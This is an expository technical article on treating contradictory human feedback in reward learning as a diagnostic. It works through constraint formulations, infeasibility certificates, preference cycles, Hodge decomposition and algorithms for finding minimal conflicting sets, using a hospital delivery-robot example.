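# Contradictory human feedback as a diagnostic in reward learning

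## What does it mean for human feedback to be jointly inconsistent?

In reward learning, a machine learning system uses what people tell it and what they do to infer a reward function, which is a rule for scoring behaviour. Training then pushes the system towards behaviour that scores highly. Engineers use reward learning because good reward functions are hard to write by hand. For example, a delivery robot rewarded only for speed will pass close to people in its way. Some robots infer a reward function from demonstrations, and developers train many chatbots on one learned from human ratings.

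People who give feedback sometimes disagree so much that no reward function could satisfy all their statements. Most methods treat such conflicts as noise and choose the reward function that fits the feedback best overall. An analyst can instead prove that the statements cannot all hold, find the smallest groups that conflict, and check whether the cause is a wrong label, an unclear instruction, a missing measurement or a real difference between people. This requires an exact definition of inconsistency, which comes from writing each piece of feedback as a constraint.

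### From feedback to constraints

Suppose a robot carries supplies through a hospital. Its designers measure two features of every run, its speed and its clearance (the distance it keeps from people). A linear reward multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, so a run scores w₁ × speed + w₂ × clearance. Learning the reward then means finding the weights w = (w₁, w₂).

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) justifies using linear rewards with an argument that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell made in 2000: linear rewards keep the computation manageable, and they usually suffice because any nonlinearity can go into the features. For example, if it matters whether the robot came within half a metre of somebody, the designers can make that a feature.

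People can tell the robot about the weights in several ways. In a comparison, someone watches two runs and picks the better one. In a demonstration, someone drives the robot along a good route. In a correction, someone pushes the robot off the path it was following, and in an emergency stop, someone presses a button to halt it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that each of these amounts to a choice among options, even where nobody laid the options out. This is least obvious for the emergency stop, but a person who presses the button could have left the robot alone, so they have chosen a future where the robot stays where it is for the rest of the run over one where it carries on.

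Every choice has a preferred behaviour and at least one rejected behaviour. Subtract the features of the rejected behaviour from those of the preferred one and call the difference d. If the person chose correctly, the preferred behaviour scores at least as high, which means

w·d ≥ 0,

where w·d is shorthand for w₁d₁ + w₂d₂. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, put all four kinds of feedback into this form. They simplify a little on the way. For a correction they compare the corrected path with the robot's original path, whereas Jeon and colleagues compare the push with every other push the person might have given.

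A demonstration yields many constraints at once, because the demonstrator implicitly preferred the chosen route to every other available route. Suppose a nurse drives the robot along a route with speed 3 and clearance 2, and the corridors also allowed routes with features (1, 3), (2, 1) and (4, 0). Subtracting each of these from (3, 2) gives the differences (2, −1), (1, 1) and (−1, 2), each of which provides a constraint. In a real building, there would be thousands of alternative routes.

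The effect appears in a small grid-world experiment by Larian and colleagues, who allowed five queries for each kind of feedback. Demonstrations left the smallest region of possible reward weights. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest region, because a comparison can rank any two runs, while a demonstration only ranks a best run against others from the same starting point.

Each constraint from a demonstration, however, assumes that the demonstrator could have taken the alternative and chose not to. The nurse may not have known that the fourth corridor was open. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the designer can get an implicit set of options wrong, because nobody observes it, and that this makes the inferred reward worse.

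### The feasible set and the margin

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) counts as feedback anything that confines the true reward to some set of rewards. Constraints of the form w·d ≥ 0 are one case. "This run is no better than that one" qualifies, and so does "this action is worth 80 per cent of that whole run". The feasible set is the intersection of all these sets, so it contains the rewards that satisfy every statement. For linear rewards, each constraint w·d ≥ 0 keeps only the weights on one side of a straight boundary.

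Feedback statements are jointly inconsistent when their feasible set is empty, meaning that no reward under consideration fits all of them. Most of the literature addresses the opposite problem, where many different rewards fit the feedback and the system may pick a wrong one. Lazzati and Metelli respond to that problem by choosing the action whose worst case over the feasible set is least bad, but an empty set has no candidate rewards to compare. More feedback can't resolve the inconsistency, because a new statement can only remove rewards from the feasible set. The set stays empty until somebody withdraws a statement or widens the class of rewards under consideration.

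As it stands, though, the definition is flawed, because the weights w = (0, 0) satisfy w·d ≥ 0 for any d. They give every run the same score, and if that reward is allowed, no collection of comparisons could be inconsistent.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) build a feasible set for each demonstrator, containing the rewards under which that person's behaviour falls short of the best possible by no more than a declared amount. They then intersect these sets. Their guarantees assume that the declared amounts never rule out the true reward. Overrating a demonstrator breaks that assumption, but the mistake will not show up as an empty feasible set, because a reward that is the same everywhere makes all behaviour equally good and so satisfies every constraint. Kim and colleagues discuss such uninformative rewards as a source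 of ambiguity, since a solver given only these constraints may return one.

The remedy is a margin, the least amount by which the preferred option must outscore the rejected one. With a margin of 1, each statement becomes

w·d ≥ 1,

and the all-zero reward fails every one of them. The choice of 1 is mostly a convention. If some w puts every preferred run strictly ahead, however slightly, then multiplying w by a large enough number brings the smallest lead up to 1. This works only while the weights may be as large as one likes.

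### Four people and one robot

Now suppose four people at the hospital each give one piece of feedback on the robot. The operator, the safety officer and the manager each compare two runs, and a ward worker corrects a route. No two of them judge the same pair of runs.

| Statement | Source | d = (speed, clearance) | What the person preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | Operator | (2, −1) | Two units more speed, at the cost of one unit of clearance |
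| c2 | Safety officer | (−1, 2) | Two units more clearance, at the cost of one unit of speed |
| c3 | Ward worker | (−1, −1) | A path one unit slower and one unit closer to people |
| c4 | Manager | (1, 1) | One unit more of both |

The operator's and the safety officer's statements are compatible, even though the two sound like opponents and might well act that way in a meeting. The operator accepted losing one unit of clearance to gain two of speed, and the officer accepted the reverse. Someone who values a unit of speed and a unit of clearance equally would accept both trades. With those weights, (1, 1), each preferred option scores exactly 1 higher than its alternative.

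The ward worker's correction is the strange one, but it can be reconciled with either of the other two statements. The table below gives the lead w·d of each preferred option under three different rewards. A statement holds where the lead is at least 1.

| Weights w | c1 (operator) | c2 (safety officer) | c3 (ward worker) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| (0, −1) | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | −2 | 1 | 1 |

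Each reward satisfies only two of the three people. No choice of weights satisfies all three, because c1 and c2 together require the weights to sum to at least 2, while c3 requires a sum of −1 or less. The three statements are therefore jointly inconsistent even though no two of them contradict each other, so checking the feedback pair by pair would not reveal the inconsistency.

Two of the rewards that reconcile the operator's feedback with the ward worker's are rather disturbing. The weights (0, −1) ignore speed and reward the robot for approaching people, while the weights (−1, 0) reward it for dawdling. Feedback is consistent in this sense if some reward in the chosen class fits it, even if nobody would want that reward.

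Whether the feedback is inconsistent therefore depends on the class. If the designers make the reasonable demand that neither weight be negative, c3 fails by itself. Larian and colleagues restrict w to length 1 at most so that they can measure the volume of the feasible set. With that cap and a margin of 1, even c1 and c2 conflict, although nothing about the operator or the officer has changed. This is because weights that sum to 2 have a length of at least √2, about 1.41. A finding of inconsistency means little unless the features, the limits on the weights and the margin are reported with it.

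### Disagreement, changes of mind and joint inconsistency

Joint inconsistency is easy to confuse with two more familiar things. One is disagreement about an item, where two people see the same pair of runs and pick differently. Annotation projects routinely measure this by giving an item to several people and counting how often their answers match. The manager and the ward worker come close to this kind of disagreement. Their differences, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), are opposites, so in terms of speed and clearance they gave opposite answers to the same question, and no weights satisfy both. But the operator, the safety officer and the ward worker never judged the same pair, so an agreement score can't be computed for them. Their conflict appears only when someone tries to fit one reward to all three.

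A person can also contradict themselves by changing their answer, for example by picking run A over run B on Monday and B over A on Tuesday. Asking the same question twice reveals this. Nobody in the hospital has contradicted themselves this way, because each person gave only one statement, and a single statement with a nonzero difference always has weights that satisfy it.

A person can also be jointly inconsistent without repeating a question, by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. No reward can fit this cycle, whatever features it uses, because A would have to score higher than itself. In the hospital case, by contrast, the operator, the safety officer and the ward worker judged separate pairs of runs, and their statements rule out only linear rewards on speed and clearance. A reward based on other measurements might still satisfy all three.

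### Error to average over, or evidence of a false assumption

So far each statement has been a hard constraint, true or false. Practice is usually softer. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one option rises smoothly with its lead in reward:

P(preferred option chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β w·d)).

β measures how reliable the person is. With β = 1, a lead of zero gives a 50 per cent chance, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 3 gives 95 per cent. As β grows, the curve approaches a step function, and in the limit the model reduces to the constraint w·d ≥ 0.

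To combine feedback, Jeon and colleagues multiply these probabilities, assuming the observations are independent given the reward. The learner can then look for the weights that make the whole collection most probable. Because none of the probabilities is ever zero, even a contradictory collection is possible under the model, though it fits less well.

In the hospital example, the differences c1, c2 and c3 add up to (0, 0), so for any weights w, the leads of the three preferred options over their alternatives also sum to zero. A negative lead lowers the log-likelihood more than a positive lead of the same size raises it, so the best Bradley–Terry fit to the three statements (with β = 1) is w = (0, 0). The robot is then indifferent between all options and models each person's choice as a coin toss. Adding the manager's c4 moves the best fit to about (0.42, 0.42), which looks like a sensible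 reward. It gives the ward worker's correction a 30 per cent probability, but anyone who saw only the weights would have no reason to ask about that correction.

On this first reading of a contradiction, people make mistakes, and pooling enough feedback will recover the true reward behind them. Much recent work assumes this from the start. *MAVRL* (2026), a method for learning from several kinds of feedback at once, treats each kind as a probabilistic observation of one shared hidden reward. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) lets each source behave as if it had a slightly different reward, but still treats those differences as departures from an ideal judge, within a total budget. One of its examples is autonomous driving, where users, safety engineers and domain experts may give different weight to safety, comfort and courtesy. But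 a safety engineer who cares more about safety than the passengers do is not obviously departing from an ideal.

On the second reading, a contradiction is evidence that an assumption is false. Statements c1, c2 and c3 rest on several assumptions: each preference was recorded correctly, each person understood the question, speed and clearance capture what they were judging, the reward is linear, and a single reward represents everyone. If no reward fits all three statements, at least one of these assumptions is false, but the contradiction alone doesn't show which. The last assumption is already in doubt. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) summarises a 2024 impossibility result that a single numerical reward cannot represent the preferences of a diverse set of users, so a learned reward may follow the majority and ignore the minority.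 It also summarises another 2024 result, that a Bradley–Terry fit can go against even a preference that every annotator shares.

The second reading is older than reward learning. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, formalized it for faulty machines. His theory combines a description of how a device should behave, the assumption that each component works, and an observation. If these are logically inconsistent, something is broken. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components such that dropping the assumption that they work restores consistency. His running example is a binary adder with five logic gates. Given the inputs 1, 0 and 1, it returns a sum digit of 1 and a carry digit of 0, and both are wrong. Three diagnoses fit. One is a single faulty gate, and the other two are pairs of faulty gates. The contradiction leaves only these three diagnoses, and Reiter used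 further measurements to choose among them.

The parallel with feedback is close. "This gate works" becomes "this statement is right", and the circuit diagram becomes "one linear reward on two features fits everyone". The one difference is that Reiter took the description of the device as given, which is reasonable for a circuit because its design is documented. No such document exists for what hospital staff want from a robot, so the description could be wrong, just as any of the statements could.

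Software engineers reached a similar view in a different way. *Making inconsistency respectable* (Gabbay and Hunter, 1991) is about reasoning with inconsistent information. *Using ViewPoints for Inconsistency Management* (Easterbrook and Nuseibeh, 1996) considers large projects whose participants hold conflicting views of the system they are building, and warns that a resolved conflict may return as the specification changes. *Making Inconsistency Respectable in Software Development* (Nuseibeh, Easterbrook and Russo, 2001) borrows Gabbay and Hunter's title and argues that an inconsistency should be a focus for learning and a trigger for action. It divides diagnosis into locating the inconsistency, identifying its cause and classifying it. It also gives a logical example in which, as in the hospital example, every pair of descriptions is consistent but the whole collection is not, and compares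 this to software modules that pass their tests in pairs but still need testing as a complete system.

In their case studies of NASA projects, developers often denied the inconsistencies that analysts reported, saying that the analysts had assumed something false or that their model was wrong. The logic leaves out such disputes. Some of the denials were face-saving, but others were fair, and the arguments that followed improved the descriptions. The ward worker could similarly object that nobody had asked what the correction was for before writing it down as (−1, −1).

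## How can a system prove that no single reward fits?

In the hospital example, one line of arithmetic about the sum of the weights exposed the contradiction. Whenever statements about a linear reward conflict, a similar argument proves that they do. Standard software can find that argument, even among ten thousand statements about forty features, where nobody could spot the contradiction by eye.

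### The test and its certificate

With only two weights, the search can be done by hand. Rewrite each of the three statements as a bound on w₁:

- c1 (operator): w₁ ≥ (1 + w₂)/2
- c2 (safety officer): w₁ ≤ 2w₂ − 1
- c3 (ward worker): w₁ ≤ −1 − w₂

A suitable w₁ exists only if the lower bound is no greater than either upper bound. Comparing c1 with c2 gives w₂ ≥ 1, and comparing c1 with c3 gives w₂ ≤ −1. No w₂ meets both conditions. This procedure, Fourier–Motzkin elimination, works for any number of weights, but the number of inequalities can grow enormously as it eliminates each weight.

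Larger problems call for linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. Let s be a shortfall that every statement may use, and find the smallest s ≥ 0 for which some w satisfies

w·dᵢ ≥ 1 − s for every statement i.

The program always has a solution, because w = 0 with s = 1 meets every constraint. If the smallest s is 0, the solver has found a reward that fits all the statements. If the statements conflict, the smallest s is exactly 1. It can't fall in between, because an s below 1 would give every preferred option a positive lead, and multiplying the weights by a large enough number would then raise every lead to at least 1, which would bring s down to 0.

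The solver also returns a multiplier for each statement. These multipliers matter because of a nineteenth-century result by Paul Gordan, which Gyula Farkas later extended to more general systems of inequalities. For any finite list of differences dᵢ, exactly one of the following is true:

- some w satisfies w·dᵢ ≥ 1 for every i;
- some multipliers λᵢ ≥ 0, not all zero, make the weighted sum λ₁d₁ + λ₂d₂ + … equal to zero.

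Both can't be true. If we multiply each statement by its λᵢ and add the results, the left side is w·0, which is 0, while the right side is the sum of the multipliers, which is positive.

Geometry explains why either a reward fits or some weighted mix of the dᵢ cancels out. Each dᵢ can be drawn as an arrow from the origin. A reward fits if all the arrows lie strictly on one side of some line through the origin (or a plane, if there are more features). If no such line exists, the arrows surround the origin closely enough for some weighted mix of them to cancel out. The gaps between neighbouring arrows for c1, c2 and c3 are all less than 180 degrees, so no line has all three on one side.

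In this case all three multipliers can be 1:

(2, −1) + (−1, 2) + (−1, −1) = (0, 0).

Adding the three statements therefore gives 0 ≥ 3, which is a certificate of infeasibility. The ward worker's and the manager's statements also form a certificate by themselves, since (−1, −1) + (1, 1) = (0, 0) and adding them gives 0 ≥ 2. The multipliers need not be equal. If the ward worker had chosen a path two units slower and two units closer to people, the multipliers would be 2 for c1, 2 for c2 and 1 for the correction, giving 0 ≥ 5.

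Anyone can check a certificate by adding it up, without trusting the software that produced it. A badly fitting reward model is weaker evidence, because a bad fit may only mean that the training went wrong. A certificate may still contain statements it doesn't need. For example, c1 + c2 + 2c3 + c4 also equals zero and involves all four people, although c3 and c4 alone conflict. Reducing a certificate to a minimal conflict is a separate task.

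A certificate is also tied to the limits on the weights. With tighter limits, less has to cancel:

| Limit on the weights | What the weighted sum of differences must look like | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Zero | c1 + c2 + c3 = (0, 0) |
| No weight may be negative | No positive component | c3 = (−1, −1), by itself |
| The weight vector has length 1 at most | Shorter than the sum of the multipliers | c1 + c2 = (1, 1), whose length of 1.41 is less than 2 |

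### Why an uninformative reward hides contradictions

Without the margin, the same additions give 0 ≥ 0, which is true, so there is no contradiction. This matters in practice because methods that describe the feasible set with linear programs are usually designed to find a reward, and they may leave uninformative rewards in the set.

Kim and colleagues' 2026 method for learning from several imperfect demonstrators cannot prove that no single reward fits. It describes each demonstrator's behaviour by how often they take each action in each situation. The reward assigns a number to each situation–action pair, so the total a demonstrator earns is linear in the reward. These numbers must be non-negative and sum to 1, which rules out the all-zero reward but allows a constant one. The constant reward satisfies every declared bound on a demonstrator's error, so the set of feasible rewards is never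 empty.

Kim and colleagues didn't design the method to find contradictions, and their theorems assume that the declared bounds are right. Under that assumption, a new demonstrator is sure to narrow the set if their declared bound is small enough and they spend enough time in situation–action pairs that nobody has visited before.

The test used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where the best policy takes the right action at every portal entrance. Each demonstrator supplied 100 runs of 40 steps and had a declared bound of 0.1. The comparison method, maximum entropy, fits one reward to all the demonstrations by likelihood. The table gives the average shortfall of the truly best behaviour under the learned reward over 20 random maps, where 0 is perfect.

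| What the demonstrators know | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one portal, all different | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second case is more impressive because none of the 20 people knows more than one portal, yet intersecting their constraints recovers a nearly correct reward, while fitting the pooled data mostly reproduces their shared mistakes. This is good evidence for treating feedback as constraints when the declared bounds are right, but it doesn't show that the method would detect a wrong bound, because the linear program would have returned a reward either way.

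For larger problems, Kim and colleagues train a neural network with penalties in place of the constraints. Violating a constraint then only raises the loss, so training produces no certificate that no single reward fits. When the right error bounds are unknown, they suggest starting with loose ones and gradually tightening them while monitoring the penalties and validation performance.

Their appendix contains a remedy, although they introduce it to get rid of uninformative rewards. Adding a statement that one demonstrator outperforms another by at least a given amount rules out the constant reward, which makes contradictions possible. For instance, suppose Ben's declared bound says he falls at most 0.1 short of the best possible behaviour, and a supervisor reports that Ana outperforms him by at least 0.3. Ana would then earn at least 0.2 more than the best possible behaviour, which no reward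 allows. Either Ben's bound or the supervisor's report is wrong, and the feasible set would not have revealed a problem without the report.

In an earlier paper, *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024) combine demonstrations with comparisons between pairs of runs. They let rewards range from −1 to 1 and point out that the set they build from demonstrations is never empty, because it always includes the all-zero reward. For comparisons, they allow the rejected run to outscore the preferred one by up to a slack ε. They warn that conflicting comparisons, which they attribute to randomness in people's answers, can drive the solution to zero. If nothing is known beforehand about how people choose, they advise starting with a large slack and reducing it until the set of rewards becomes trivial or infeasible.

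With slack, each hospital statement reads w·d ≥ −ε, and adding c1, c2 and c3 gives 0 ≥ −3ε. The slack therefore can't go below 0, and at 0 the only weights that fit are (0, 0). If each weight may range from −1 to 1, the operator's and the safety officer's statements on their own allow the slack to fall to −1, where the weights (1, 1) still fit. A negative slack is a margin, and statements leave room for one exactly when they are consistent.

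In the 2024 framework, the collapse of the set is a reason to stop tightening. It could equally be a reason to look for a wrong label. Kim and colleagues discuss requiring a strict gap in reward between two runs, which would exclude the all-zero reward. But in their experiment on comparisons, the simulated evaluators always picked the run with the higher true reward, so the data contained no contradictions.

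### When every outcome has its own score

A linear reward on two features is a narrow class. At the other extreme, the designers could ignore features and give every outcome a free score of its own. "A is better than B" then becomes

score(A) − score(B) ≥ 1.

In this class, a contradiction is exactly a cycle of preferences. For a weighted sum of such statements to cancel, any outcome that loses in one of them must win in another. A walk can therefore start at any winner in the certificate, move to an outcome it beat, then to an outcome that one beat, and so on, without reaching a dead end. Since there are finitely many outcomes, the walk must eventually return to one it has visited, which completes a cycle. Conversely, if there is no cycle, the outcomes can be listed with every winner above the outcomes it beat, and numbering the list from the bottom gives scores that fit. A computer can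 check for cycles by following the preferences from outcome to outcome, without linear programming.

A group's preferences can form a cycle even when each member's preferences are consistent. In a Condorcet cycle, a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent human preferences over a language model's responses if and only if those preferences contain no Condorcet cycle. It also proves that, under mild assumptions, the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

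So far we have used only the direction of each preference, but the Bradley–Terry model also ties the strength of a preference to the difference in reward. If a fraction p of people choose A over B, the log-odds log(p/(1 − p)) must equal A's reward minus B's. These differences sum to zero around any cycle, so the log-odds must too. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves that on a connected set of comparisons, a scalar reward reproduces the log-odds if and only if they sum to zero around every cycle.

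Preferences can fail this stricter test without any majority cycle. For example, if A beats B 52.5 per cent of the time, A beats C 52.5 per cent of the time and B beats C 73 per cent of the time, the log-odds are about 0.1, 0.1 and 1. The log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A sum to 0.1 + 1 − 0.1 = 1 rather than 0, so no reward reproduces all three percentages.

The Bradley–Terry fit can then rank the wrong option first. When every pair gets the same number of votes, the fit ranks the options by their total wins. With 100 votes on each pair, A gets about 105 wins and B about 121, so the fit puts B first, even though A wins a majority against B and against C.

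Xing constructs a reversal of this kind and explains it by attention. In Xing's model, people notice differences more easily in some pairs than in others, so a large but subtle difference can look like a near tie. On this account, a loop that doesn't sum to zero need not mean that anyone's values are circular. Xing also analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two language models' answers, and found a larger cyclic component than sampling noise would explain.

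Feedback can be consistent and still wrong. If everybody gives concise answers the same bonus, that bonus acts like part of each answer's score and cancels around every loop, so the loops don't reveal it. Xing notes that a Bradley–Terry reward can represent such a bias perfectly, although it isn't what people would value after careful thought.

### Measuring how cyclic the preferences are

The feasibility test gives only a yes or no. With thousands of comparisons the answer will often be no, and an analyst will want to know how far the preferences are from an ordinary ranking. *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) measures this by treating the comparisons as flows on a network, where each item is a point and the number on a link is the strength of the preference. The Hodge decomposition then splits these flows into a part that comes from scores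 and a part made up only of cycles.

Least squares gives the first part by finding the scores whose differences best match the flows. Subtracting those differences from the flows leaves a remainder whose inflow equals its outflow at every item. The cyclic share is the sum of the squared remainders divided by the sum of the squared flows. It ranges from 0, when the score differences match the flows exactly, to 1, when they account for none of the flows.

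Three items are enough to show how it works. A minus sign below means the preference is reversed, so the first row is the loop in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

| Flows: A over B, B over C, A over C | Best scores for A, B, C | Remainders | Cyclic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, −1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2/3, 0, −2/3 | 1/3, 1/3, −1/3 | 1/9 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 1, 0, −1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

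The middle row needs care because one ninth of its squared total is cyclic, even though the order is consistent and the scores 2, 1 and 0 pass the feasibility test. The cyclic part comes from recording every win as 1, whatever its strength. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, A should lead C by 2, but that win is also recorded as 1.

The effect grows with the number of items. If six items are perfectly ordered and each of the 15 pairs is recorded as a win of 1, the cyclic share is 2/9. For long lists, it approaches one third. A positive cyclic share therefore doesn't prove that preferences form a cycle. Jiang and colleagues make the same distinction between intransitivity, which concerns only the order, and inconsistency, which concerns the numbers.

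The decomposition can also help locate the inconsistency. Jiang and colleagues separate circular flow around triangles from circular flow that appears only in longer loops, and show that the second kind vanishes when every pair has been compared. They tested the method on Netflix ratings of six films, recording for each pair how much more often viewers rated one film higher than the other. The cyclic share was 0.30. Much of the inconsistency involved one pair, *Witness* and *October Sky*. In two triangles containing that pair, the average circular flow was about four times the difference between the two films' fitted scores. Different ranking methods disagreed about which of the two should come first, but the rest of the ranking could still be useful.

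This version averages the judgements on each pair before it starts, so it can't distinguish a pair that splits people evenly from one that leaves everybody indifferent. *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2017) keeps each worker's judgement separate. Its decomposition has separate components for disagreement about the same pair, triangles, longer loops, and position bias, such as a careless worker's habit of favouring whichever option comes first.

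A large cyclic part need not be an error. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) adds a cyclic component to a Bradley–Terry reward to model preferences for language models. This means giving up the single reward, which is reasonable if the cycles are real but less so if they come from bad labels.

### What a flexible reward can absorb

Every certificate so far depends on which class of rewards is allowed. The three hospital statements conflict if the reward must be linear in speed and clearance. But if each run can have its own score and all six runs are different, the designers can satisfy all three statements by scoring the preferred runs 1 and the rejected runs 0. This works even for the ward worker and the manager, whose differences are exact opposites.

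Widening the class of rewards can remove contradictions but never add them, because any reward that fitted before is still available. With enough features, contradictions may become impossible. If no difference dᵢ is a weighted combination of the others, some w gives every preferred option a lead of exactly 1, whichever options people preferred. A reward with 1,000 features can usually fit 500 comparisons even if the labels come from coin tosses. The reward models that developers build on top of language models often have thousands of features and can adjust them during training.

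Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, appear to find the opposite, that richer features expose more cycles. Their example has three responses to one prompt, described by two yes-or-no features: (1, 0) for the first response, (0, 1) for the second and (1, 1) for the third. Two thirds of people prefer the first to the second, two thirds the second to the third, and two thirds the third to the first. A reward that uses only the first feature gives the first and third responses the same score, so it predicts an even split between them when the real split is two to one. A reward that uses both features can score all three differently, but no set of scores can match all three majority preferences because they form a cycle.

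The two claims are compatible. Dong and colleagues divide the reward model's avoidable loss into a part due to features that don't fully distinguish different responses and a part due to preferences that no scalar reward can fit. Richer features reduce the first part and tend to increase the second, but the cycle was already in people's preferences. If each preference is written as a hard statement, the poorer reward already fails on the one comparing the third response with the first, because the two responses have the same value on the only feature it uses and the statement becomes 0 ≥ 1. The richer reward can satisfy that statement by itself and fails only when all three are combined.

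In experiments on the Jester, Sushi and MT-Bench preference data sets, Dong and colleagues found that the first part of the loss fell and the second rose as they made the features finer. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

A cycle is the only contradiction that adding features cannot resolve. But a data set can contain a cycle only if its comparisons connect, which is a serious limitation for language models. Dong and colleagues describe the usual training example as a prompt with two candidate responses. If every prompt appears only once, the comparisons don't connect, so no chain of preferences can lead back to where it started. A sufficiently flexible reward can then fit every comparison perfectly, and could still do so if someone reversed half the labels.

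Consistency in such a data set is therefore very weak evidence that people agree. A less flexible reward may still produce contradictions across prompts, but these depend on its features, as the hospital conflict depends on speed and clearance.

A developer can make contradictions detectable by collecting comparisons that overlap. If 600 comparisons are spread over 600 prompts, they can't form a cycle. If they instead cover 100 prompts with four responses each, they include all six pairs for every prompt and form 400 triangles, any of which could be a cycle. The drawback is that the reward model is trained on a sixth as many prompts. Annotators must also judge each pair separately. If one annotator ranks the four responses in a single list, the six resulting comparisons can't form a cycle, because they all follow the same order. To reveal direct disagreement, the developer must also give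 the same pair to more than one person.

Xu and colleagues show that the overlap can be planned before anyone has answered. One of their methods repeatedly picks the pair of items whose comparison would most increase the network's connectivity, without using any labels. They wanted to rank items accurately on a limited budget and to avoid long loops that don't break down into triangles, because such loops can make the final ranking depend on the method. The same planning would suit a developer looking for contradictions, since a cycle of three comparisons leaves far less to re-examine than a cycle of thirty.

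## How are the smallest conflicting sets found?

A certificate can include more statements than the contradiction needs, as c1 + c2 + 2c3 + c4 = (0, 0) does in the hospital example. With thousands of statements, the certificate could include many unnecessary ones, and an analyst who plans to follow up with people about their feedback needs a shorter list.

A minimal conflict is an inconsistent set of statements that becomes consistent when any one is removed. The hospital has two: the pair {c3, c4} (ward worker and manager) and the trio {c1, c2, c3} (operator, safety officer and ward worker). The trio is minimal even though the pair is smaller, because no two of its statements conflict.

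A minimal repair is a set of statements whose removal makes the rest consistent, where putting any one of them back would make the rest inconsistent again. Removing c3 alone is a minimal repair. Removing both c3 and c4 also restores consistency, but it isn't minimal because c4 could have stayed.

### Leaving out one statement at a time

The simplest way to find a minimal conflict is the deletion filter. Chinneck and Dravnieks developed it for debugging large optimisation models in *Locating Minimal Infeasible Constraint Sets in Linear Programs* (1991). The filter goes through the statements one at a time, leaving each one out and testing whether the others are consistent. If they still conflict, the statement isn't needed for a conflict, and the filter discards it for good. If they are consistent, the filter puts the statement back.

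| Left out | Statements tested | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | c2, c3, c4 | Conflict | Discard c1 |
| c2 | c3, c4 | Conflict | Discard c2 |
| c3 | c4 | Consistent | Keep c3 |
| c4 | c3 | Consistent | Keep c4 |

This run ends at the pair {c3, c4}. In the reverse order, the filter first removes c4, because c1, c2 and c3 still conflict without it. Leaving out any one of those three makes the other two consistent, so the filter keeps them all and returns {c1, c2, c3}.

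The order of testing determines which people appear in the report. In this example, the filter reports the trio if it tests c4 before both c1 and c2, and otherwise it reports the pair, so 16 of the 24 possible orders give the pair. *Feasibility and Infeasibility in Optimization* (Chinneck, 2007) gives the general rule that the filter reports the conflict whose first member comes latest in the order. If the filter simply follows the order of rows in a file, the choice of conflict is arbitrary.

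The additive method starts with an empty set and adds statements one at a time until they conflict. The last one added must belong to a conflict, so the method keeps it, starts again with only the kept statements, and repeats until those conflict by themselves. With the order c1, c2, c3, c4, it stops at c3, before reaching the manager's statement, and ends with the trio. The deletion filter reported the pair from the same data in the same order.

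The deletion filter runs one test per statement, so ten thousand statements require ten thousand tests, but for linear rewards these are usually fast. Each linear program differs from the previous one by a single statement, so the solver can start from its last answer. Chinneck reports that the whole filter usually takes a small fraction of the time needed to discover the infeasibility. The filter can also use the certificate to remove every statement with a multiplier of zero before testing begins.

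Sometimes the certificate is already a minimal conflict. If the multipliers are scaled to sum to 1, the possible certificates form a shape with flat sides. In *On the Maximum Feasible Subsystem Problem, IISs and IIS-hypergraphs*, Amaldi, Pfetsch and Trotter (2002) cite Gleeson and Ryan's theorem that each corner of this shape corresponds to exactly one minimal conflict. In the hospital example the shape is a line segment. One end, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0), is the trio, and the other, (0, 0, 1/2, 1/2), is the pair. The certificate that involves all four people lies between them. The simplex method, a standard way of solving linear programs, stops at corners, so a single run can produce a minimal conflict. But it offers little control over which one, and Chinneck notes that filtering by multipliers tends to lead to larger conflicts.

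### Discarding statements in blocks

The deletion filter runs one test for every statement, even if nearly all are irrelevant. *QUICKXPLAIN* (Junker, 2004) introduced a divide-and-conquer method that can discard many statements with one test.

QuickXplain splits an ordered list of statements into two halves. It holds the first half fixed and searches the second half for the statements needed to complete a conflict. If the first half already conflicts by itself, QuickXplain discards the whole second half. Otherwise, it holds the needed statements fixed instead and searches the first half for the rest of the conflict. It splits each half again in the same way until it reaches single statements.

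In the hospital example, the halves are {c1, c2} and {c3, c4}. The statements c1 and c2 are consistent, so the conflict must include something from the second half. Adding c3 produces a conflict, so c3 is needed and c4 isn't. QuickXplain then keeps c3 and returns to the first half. Since c3 is consistent with c1 alone and with c2 alone, the conflict needs both, and QuickXplain returns {c1, c2, c3}.

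This takes five tests, one more than the deletion filter, because the list is so short. With 1,024 statements and a conflict of three, finding each member of the conflict takes ten halvings, with at most two tests per halving. The total is about 60 tests at most, compared with 1,024 for the deletion filter.

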